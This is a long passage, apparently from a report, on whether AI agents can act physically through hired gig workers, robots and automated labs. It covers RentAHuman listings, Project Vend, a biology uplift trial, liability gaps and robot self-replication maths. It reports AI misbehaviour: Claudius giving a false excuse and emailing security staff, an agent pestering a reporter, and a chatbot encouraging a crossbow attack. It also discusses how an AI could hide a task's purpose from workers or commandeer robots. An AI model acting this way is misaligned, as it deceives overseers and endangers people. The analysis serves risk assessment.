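Even 37 may be too high, because 35 of those listings show no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers get free work by having applicants do the job as part of applying. To test this, one of them applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. The researchers conclude that this happens widely, but one attempt is weak evidence. Some customers may have closed listings they no longer wanted.

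The researchers sort the harmful jobs into six kinds: creating fraudulent accounts, impersonating someone, gathering information about people or places, faking popularity on social media, getting around login checks, and abusing referral bonuses. The counts for the six kinds add up to 35, but the researchers elsewhere treat 51 listings as abusive, so between 12 and 17 percent of the listings were harmful. AI may have little to do with this. Earlier studies cited in the paper found this kind of abuse in about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people do the hiring.

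The site could have caught much of it. The researchers wrote seven simple rules, such as looking for requests to move the conversation to another app, and these flagged 52 listings with only one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A careful fraudster could also reword the request to avoid being flagged.

### Was an AI really the customer?

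About a third of the listings, 99 of the 303, came through the API or MCP rather than the website. Autonomous AI didn't necessarily post all of them, because a person can write a short script that posts jobs through the API with no AI involved, or tell an agent exactly what to ask for. Mehta and Deshkumar also make this point.

There is good evidence that programs posted the jobs. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system posted requests for workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address that means "this same computer", which only a program running there could use. But the speed of posting shows only that a program sent the listings, not who decided what to request.

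The figure could also be too low, since an agent that uses the ordinary website looks just like a person. Workers have even less information about whether a customer is an agent, because the site labelled the customer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came from programs. Account names are unreliable too, since anyone can call an account "Claude", and the busiest account used that name and two others.

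A few listings look more like an agent's own work. An account called Cursor Agent, apparently a coding assistant in a programmer's editor, posted seven software and design jobs. It may have been passing on parts of its task without the programmer knowing. Another account, Clawdia, posted a request for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The researchers see a complete path from a program to physical action with no apparent human review.

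In one listing that could have come from a film, an account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for a 3D designer to design the shell of a companion robot, with exact dimensions, screw positions and holes for a camera. The account wrote, "I need a body," and 31 people applied. The researchers think the technical detail and the speed of posting are consistent with an AI author.

If so, Bubo's request is odd under the earlier test of means and ends, in which a machine that only wants a job done would accept a crew instead of a body. Bubo had a very large crew available and asked it for a body. But a hobbyist with a sense of humour could have written the request, and so could a language model told to play a robot, since it would have been trained on plenty of stories in which robots talk like this. A shell for a companion robot also wouldn't give a language model much that it lacked.

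### Many workers and little work

Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, offered himself for hire on the site for two days and earned nothing. No agent approached him, even after he set his rate at $5 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for jobs himself, but got no reply about the first, which offered $10 for tweeting about a podcast. An AI start-up's agent, Adi, offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him.

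Adi shows one way a machine makes a worse boss than a person. A human customer with one bunch of flowers to deliver would have given up or found someone else, but an agent can keep sending messages with almost no effort. Rogers could ignore Adi, but the people in *Eagle Eye* could not so easily ignore the AI giving them orders.

Other reporters found the same shortage of work. In *Jobless Men Keep Going*, Wilkins describes a job board meant for AI agents that job seekers had overrun within a week. Futurism's *Liberation Day* found the site busier a few weeks later, but the usual job was to stand in public with a sign that said an AI had hired the person holding it. It also covers a job that involved releasing a lobster. People were behind the supposed agent in that case, and the job led to a dispute over a $270 payment.

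Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells the harshest account, from the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. The researcher Christopher Helm found he could download the site's data without a password. Of 500,000 profiles, more than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Three people who had said a famous bot hired them admitted that they had contacted it first and that the deals took place on the social network X.

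Artificial Studio sells AI tools and contrasts them with RentAHuman, so it has a reason to make the site look bad. It also treats the business as a scheme to resell a valuable web address, mainly because Liteplo posted that it could become "the most profitable domain trade of the decade", which could easily have been a joke. The claim about bookings is more believable because it fits the 35 completed listings with nobody hired.

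Liteplo's profile in *RentAHuman*, a listing by the start-up investor Y Combinator, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Some of that money may have come from the workers, since Artificial Studio reports that people paid $10 a month for a verification badge meant to get agents to notice them. If all the revenue came from badges, about 2,000 job seekers were paying for them when there was hardly any work.

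### RentAHuman at the end of 2026

The site has survived, but it isn't growing much. It claimed about 776,000 sign-ups in July and just over 787,000 profiles in early December. Its homepage gives no figure for completed jobs. The site still invites visitors to "Give your AI a body," but it now also sells services that customers don't need an AI to use, such as putting an advertising sign on a busy corner, testing an app or finding out which of two designs people prefer.

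People do sometimes get paid now. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) describes a worker who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours. The artist Peter Weiler had hired him for an art project, though his sign said in Hungarian and English that an AI had. In Porto, someone earned 9 euros for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing gave no reason.

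Liteplo told iProfesional that most jobs come from people who run or use AI agents, not from autonomous systems. He is probably right, since he would benefit from claiming the opposite. RentAHuman shows that an agent can find and pay a person, but not that agents do so often. Enough people are willing to do the work, but few agents seem to have both an errand and an owner who will let them spend money on it.

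### AI managers with human staff

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, put the model Claude in charge of a tiny shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. It couldn't fill the fridge, so it asked Andon Labs' employees to do it, and they charged by the hour.

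Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the physical work went smoothly, because Andon Labs had agreed in advance to supply the workers. The shop lost money over about a month. Claudius, the AI agent running it, sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

Around 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model couldn't wear clothes, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security staff. It later attributed the episode to an April Fool's joke, though nobody had played one. Claudius is a real AI that acted as though it had a body, but there is no sign that it wanted one. It had been playing a shopkeeper for weeks, and the shopkeepers in its training text have bodies.

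In a second phase, Anthropic gave the job to newer models with better tools, and the shop did much better. But after someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is less than California's minimum wage.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. Andon Labs is their formal employer, so they keep their pay and legal rights if the agent makes a mistake.

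Luna's staff do much more as human intermediaries than someone who holds up a sign. They come back every day, learn the job and can notice when an instruction makes no sense. That makes them more useful to an agent, and also more likely to find out if it is doing something wrong. But we can't learn from these shops how an agent would manage without people like those at Andon Labs, who sign the lease, pay the wages and can switch it off.

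### Can an AI guide untrained hands?

Many of the tasks that worry safety researchers take training, unlike delivering beer. To get laboratory work done, an AI would need either skilled people, who might ask questions, or unskilled people who could follow its instructions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested how much such instructions help. They gave 153 novices a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet.

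The AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, which hints at one. For example, 53 people with AI and 42 without it succeeded at growing cells, though a gap of that size could be chance.

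These models did very well on written biology tests, so a lack of knowledge probably wasn't the main problem. A novice has to keep samples clean, measure tiny volumes and notice when something looks wrong, and correct written instructions cover only part of that. In the muscle stimulation experiment by Ho and colleagues, volunteers corrected the machine's mistakes because they already knew roughly how to open a pill bottle, but novices don't have that kind of everyday knowledge about growing cells.

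Hong and colleagues tested models that newer ones have far surpassed, so their result is a poor guide to what an AI could do for a novice today. Better models might give clearer instructions or spot mistakes in a photograph. An AI that watched constantly through a head camera, as in Cotra's scenario, might help even more. The novice would still need time to practice.

The people in the trial also wanted to succeed and could ask any question. An AI that had to hide the purpose of the work would have a harder time because it couldn't explain why a step mattered, and beginners often learn from such explanations which mistakes are serious.

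### Who is responsible if the worker doesn't know the purpose?

The man walking in circles in Porto did nothing wrong, but he didn't know what the job was for, and a job like his could be one part of a crime. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer in Iran, imagines an agent whose user wants to know everything about someone's daily routine. The agent splits the job into small errands for different workers, so that only it and its user know the purpose. Like these workers, the gem cutter in *Eagle Eye* doesn't know what his work is for.

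Criminal law already covers people who are used in this way. If someone pays a courier to deliver a parcel and the courier doesn't know it contains poison, the courier is an innocent agent and the sender is guilty. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) says that the same principle would probably protect a worker who didn't know the purpose of a task, and that the worker's liability would rise with their knowledge.

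If an AI agent takes the sender's place, a court can't convict it, because it isn't a legal person and can't have a guilty mind. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term that the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose behaviour nobody could foresee or control.

Krook describes three situations in which this could happen. In one, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. In another, the user is anonymous, so nobody knows what they intended. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime and the agents hire people to carry it out.

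A user who orders a crime should be guilty whether they use an agent or a telephone, and an anonymous user is mainly a problem for the police. The harder case is a user who gives an agent a lawful goal that leads to a crime. The law has a gap here because the user didn't ask for the crime, the developer didn't foresee it and the worker didn't know about it. JURIST adds that an agent can produce an unlawful instruction that its user never wrote or read.

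But the gap may shrink as people learn how agents behave. Criminal law often punishes recklessness as well as intent, and civil courts consider what a careful person should have foreseen. The first person whose agent hired a burglar might be genuinely surprised, but after a few such cases, someone who gave an agent a credit card and stopped paying attention would have a weaker excuse.

Krook proposes closing the gap by making users and workers strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, meaning they could be found guilty without proof of intent or carelessness. Deliberately bypassing an AI's safeguards would be a separate offence, and developers would be responsible for harm to the public. He rejects punishing the AI itself as impractical. Strict liability makes sense for users, who choose the goal and can set a spending limit, but it seems harsh on workers, who have the least information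 and may have earned only $25.

A chatbot has already encouraged a crime without paying anyone. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot companion about his plan, and it had replied approvingly. The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. Krook argues that a person who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts accept even a few words as encouragement. Chail came up with the plan himself, though, so the chatbot encouraged the crime rather than directing it.

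Ordinary jobs raise legal questions too. If an agent doesn't pay, the worker could try to sue its developer, the site, or the company that owns the account, according to JURIST. The worker might also count as an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their work, but courts in Amsterdam and France have since ruled in Uber's favor. A worker would have a stronger case for employee status if the agent specified every detail of the task.

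As a more modest remedy, Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the site show whether each job came from a person using the website or from a program. This would be easy because the site already records it. Workers would learn a little about who was hiring them, but not why.

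## How much can AI now do through robots and automated laboratories?

An AI agent that can't find a reliable person to hire could try a robot instead. Factories have about five million robots. General AI models can now control some kinds of robot well enough to follow instructions in ordinary language, though they do well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder. A few laboratories let an AI choose experiments for machines to carry out, but people still load the chemicals.

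### How a general model controls a robot

Most factory robots repeat movements that a programmer set in advance. A general model works in a loop instead:

1. Cameras send images to the model, along with an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf".
2. The model works out the next step, such as reaching for the handle.
3. It sends the robot either movements, in the form of target positions for the joints, or a request to separate software that can already make the robot walk or grasp.
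4. The robot moves, and new images go back to the model, which then carries on, corrects the movement or stops.

A vision-language-action model turns images and words directly into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest one in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that in a factory trial, a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. This division makes sense because a robot can take a few seconds to choose the next part but has to react at once if a cup slips.

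The last step of the loop is hard because the model has to recognise from video that something has finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives the example of knowing when to stop pouring coffee. The model found the right moment with 91.3 percent accuracy and was off by about a second on average. An error of a second can overfill a cup, though it hardly matters when a robot is putting away a metal bracket.

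Chatbots can also control robots with help. Anthropic found that general models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

The essay *Robot-Use Agents* treats the robot as one more tool for an AI agent. The drawbacks it lists are the delay between commands while the model thinks and lower reliability than conventional robot software. Its author suspects that engineers can overcome both, and that agents may soon be able to use any device on the internet. A disembodied AI would then need only a login to use a robot, and would not have to build one or learn how to move it.

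Robot makers are trying to stop their machines from obeying harmful instructions. Google DeepMind has published a test of hundreds of prompts that disguise such instructions as normal requests. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind's general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. This resistance protects against a person or program that tries to trick the model, but it wouldn't help much if the harmful behavior came from the model controlling the robot.

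### Why hands are harder to train than language

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other reasons, but no comparable record exists of how people use their hands. Videos show where fingers go but not how hard they press, and a robot's fingers are shaped differently.

Companies have to make the training data for robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that a person steers a robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. If each attempt takes a minute, recording 500 attempts at a single task fills a working day.

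Small errors can also ruin a physical task. A robot that drops an egg can't recover the way a chatbot can after choosing an odd word. Tasks that sound alike can also differ greatly in difficulty. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the model that came before 2.5. With one type of robot hand, the model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, probably because screwing one in requires lining up the threads first. With a different hand, the robot picked things up from a shelf 76 percent of the time and from the floor 46 percent.

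The newer model is much better at some of these jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Google DeepMind tried more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, and found that the robots also worked 20 to 30 percent faster. These are the company's own laboratory results. The robot still fails at sweeping about half the time, so it isn't ready to clean a house, but this is fast progress for one generation.

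The designer of the challenges told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that a robot would need a sense of force to put a key in a lock or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. For tasks like these, at least, the main obstacle seems to have been a shortage of demonstrations, and companies can pay to collect more.

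### A car factory and a simulator

Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 recently worked in two active Mercedes-Benz factories, one in Hungary and one in Germany. Without a human operator, it picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the production line needed them and put them in the right containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that the robot's AI model needed only a few weeks of extra training and did only slightly worse on the real line than before.

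It was a proof of concept, though, and the companies haven't disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or how fast the line was moving. The meaning of the 96 percent figure also depends on what counts as a success. If it refers to single brackets, a container of ten would be completely right only about 66 percent of the time (0.96<sup>10</sup>). One reader quoted by 智东西 said the other 4 percent is what matters on an assembly line. At that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets in a shift would make about 40 mistakes, which someone would have to find.

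A factory also removes most of the difficulties a robot would face elsewhere. The floor is flat, the lighting is constant, the brackets are always the same few shapes, and staff refill the bins. A robot that had to set up a secret workshop in a strange building would have to deal with locked doors, missing tools and parts that didn't fit.

A simulator removes even more of the difficulties of running a real robot. Simulated motors don't wear out unless a programmer makes them, and the slipperiness of a simulated floor is the programmer's guess. After a fall, the software can start again with an undamaged robot. A simulator can also pause while a slow model computes its next action, whereas a real humanoid that is losing its balance may fall during the delay. Success in a simulator is therefore better evidence that a model can plan a robot's actions than that it could run a real robot in a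 home kitchen.

### How many robots are there to use?

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in use rose 9 percent to 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place. The IFR also reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

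Humanoid robots are still rare. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the International Federation of Robotics' first count, which found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. The count covers robots that look roughly human, with or without legs, and work by themselves in places designed for people. It excludes consumer and military humanoids. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many of the 7,000 weren't doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data. Carmakers had between a few and a few dozen in each plant.

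TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites the market research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) adds that the market was worth over $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot. Of these robots, 69 percent went to research and education, shows, and government data-collection centres, down from about 84 percent in 2025. That leaves fewer than 8,000 for all other uses, including factories, shops and homes.

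Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments in 2030 range from more than 750,000 (IDC) to 1.2 million (Bank of America). Bank of America also expects 90,000 in 2026. To reach that, companies would have to ship more than twice as many in the second half of the year as in the first.

Ultron takes over a factory and soon has an army of drones. An AI that took over every humanoid robot in the federation's count would control about 7,000, many of them in universities. It could do more with the five million industrial robots, but those can't leave the buildings where they're installed.

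Humanoid robots may be the wrong way to think about automation, however. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on how AI could transform manufacturing, argues that "cartoonish" pictures of humanoids replacing factory workers make the idea less credible. It starts instead from what people do in production, which is to see, think and move things with their hands. Machines can increasingly do all three without looking like people. Humanoids are useful mainly in buildings that already suit human workers, and new factories could be designed without features such as stairs that make a human shape useful.

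### Laboratories that run an AI's experiments

In an automated laboratory, machines measure and mix the liquids, and an AI only has to describe the experiment in a format the machines can read. It doesn't have to talk a novice through delicate work, as AI did in Hong and colleagues' biology trial.

*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes experiments that GPT-5 designed and an automated laboratory carried out. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, without keeping any cells alive. Many recipes are possible, and small changes affect the cost. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, Ginkgo's machines made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions, and the cost of making the protein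 fell to 40 percent below the best earlier result.

People still loaded the ingredients, improved the procedures and supervised the system. They had also chosen a problem that suits a machine. Unlike an experiment on mice, the project used one test protein, needed only a drop of liquid for each reaction, and could run thousands of reactions side by side.

Faster equipment can also help. In most automated chemistry laboratories, the system sits idle while a reaction runs, sometimes for an hour. Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* by keeping the chemicals flowing through the apparatus and measuring them as often as every half second. They collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. A machine-learning program used the data to choose each new experiment in a search for better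 recipes for quantum dots, which are tiny crystals used in screens and sensors.

Both laboratories shorten the physical part of the work, which matters because that part limits how much time faster thinking can save. But the AI could change only the recipe. A different kind of experiment would have required someone to install different equipment, and that person would probably have asked why. General robots might eventually take over some of this work, since Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5 included transferring liquids. Until they do, an AI in an automated laboratory can run experiments quickly but depends on staff to supply nearly everything the equipment handles.

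### Robots that make robots

So far, people build nearly all of the machines that an AI could use. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if that changed. Its essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. It designs better products and factories and tells people what to do, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
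2. Robots replace the workers. Robot factories build more robot factories, and with present-day physical technology the whole system could double about once a year.
3. Tiny machines build things from individual atoms or molecules, and could eventually double in days or weeks.

The first stage needs no robots at all. Cotra's workers, who follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece, would fit into it well.

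The second stage depends on a loop in which robots can build more factories, which make more robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss why such a loop is more plausible in physical industry than in software. One reason is that software research tends to get harder as researchers use up the easy improvements, while a second robot factory can simply copy the first.

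Suppose there are one million general robots, each able to do the work of one person, and their number doubles every year. There are about 3.5 billion workers in the world, or 3,500 times as many. Eleven doublings multiply the robots by 2,048 and twelve multiply them by 4,096, so the robots would catch up in just under twelve years. In general, if *d* is the doubling time, *N* the number of workers and *R* the number of robots at the start:

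time to catch up = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*R*)

With *N*/*R* at 3,500, the logarithm is about 11.8. The doubling time makes an enormous difference:

| Doubling time | Time for one million robots to reach 3.5 billion |
|---|---|
| Seven years | About 82 years |
| Two years | About 24 years |
| One year | About 12 years |
| Six months | About 6 years |
| One month | About 1 year |
| One week | About 12 weeks |

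The number of industrial robots has recently been doubling in a little under seven years, and on that trend nobody now working would see them catch up. Bank of America forecasts that humanoids will go from 90,000 a year to 1.2 million in four years. That means doubling about every 13 months, which is much closer to Forethought's second stage. But people would still do most of the work of making those robots, and growth that starts from almost nothing rarely continues at the same rate.

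The starting number of robots matters much less. With 100,000 robots instead of a million, and yearly doubling, the wait would be a little over three years longer. A robot that ran day and night would work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so two fewer doublings would be needed. A slow or clumsy robot would lose some of that gain.

The calculation also assumes that the robots spend their time making more robots. If half of them grew food or built houses instead, the doubling time would be about two years rather than one. A company that owned the robots would have to give up most of what it could earn from them today to have more of them later.

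### What the robots would run out of

At yearly doubling, robot factories would have to make about 1.75 billion robots in the final twelve months. If each robot weighed 70 kilograms, together they would weigh about as much as the roughly 90 million cars the world now makes in a year. Parts are a more obvious problem than total weight, because the supply of chips, batteries, precise gears or strong magnets for motors could run short long before steel did.

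Energy would be a bigger strain. If each robot used 500 watts on average, 3.5 billion of them would need about half of the electricity the world generates now, not counting the factories and the data centres that ran the AI. The robots could build power stations, but that would leave fewer of them to build more robots.

Supply chains seem to be the most serious objection. Robot factories can't keep copying themselves unless the mines, refineries and chip plants that supply them grow just as quickly. If the number of robots could double in a year but a new mine took five years to open, mining would soon limit robot production. The speed of expansion also depends on permits, ore that may be hard to reach, and equipment that only a few companies know how to make. AI could improve the designs and find substitutes for scarce materials, but someone would still have to test the substitutes. Davidson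 and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and also consider limits from natural resources.

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong proposes avoiding these supply chains by growing robots instead. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight every one to three days. The reader imagines small artificial creatures that multiply as quickly, then merge into large ones that build ordinary mines and factories. Flies show that such speed is physically possible, but they also depend on a supply chain, since something has to grow the fruit they eat. Nobody knows how to design animals that can merge and do construction work.

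Forethought's yearly doubling is therefore better read as how fast robot numbers might grow if everything they needed kept pace than as a forecast. Even at that rate, few robots would be built in the first half of the period, and half of the final total would be built in the last year. After six years there would be 64 million robots, equal to less than 2 percent of the human workforce, and people would still be running most of the mines.
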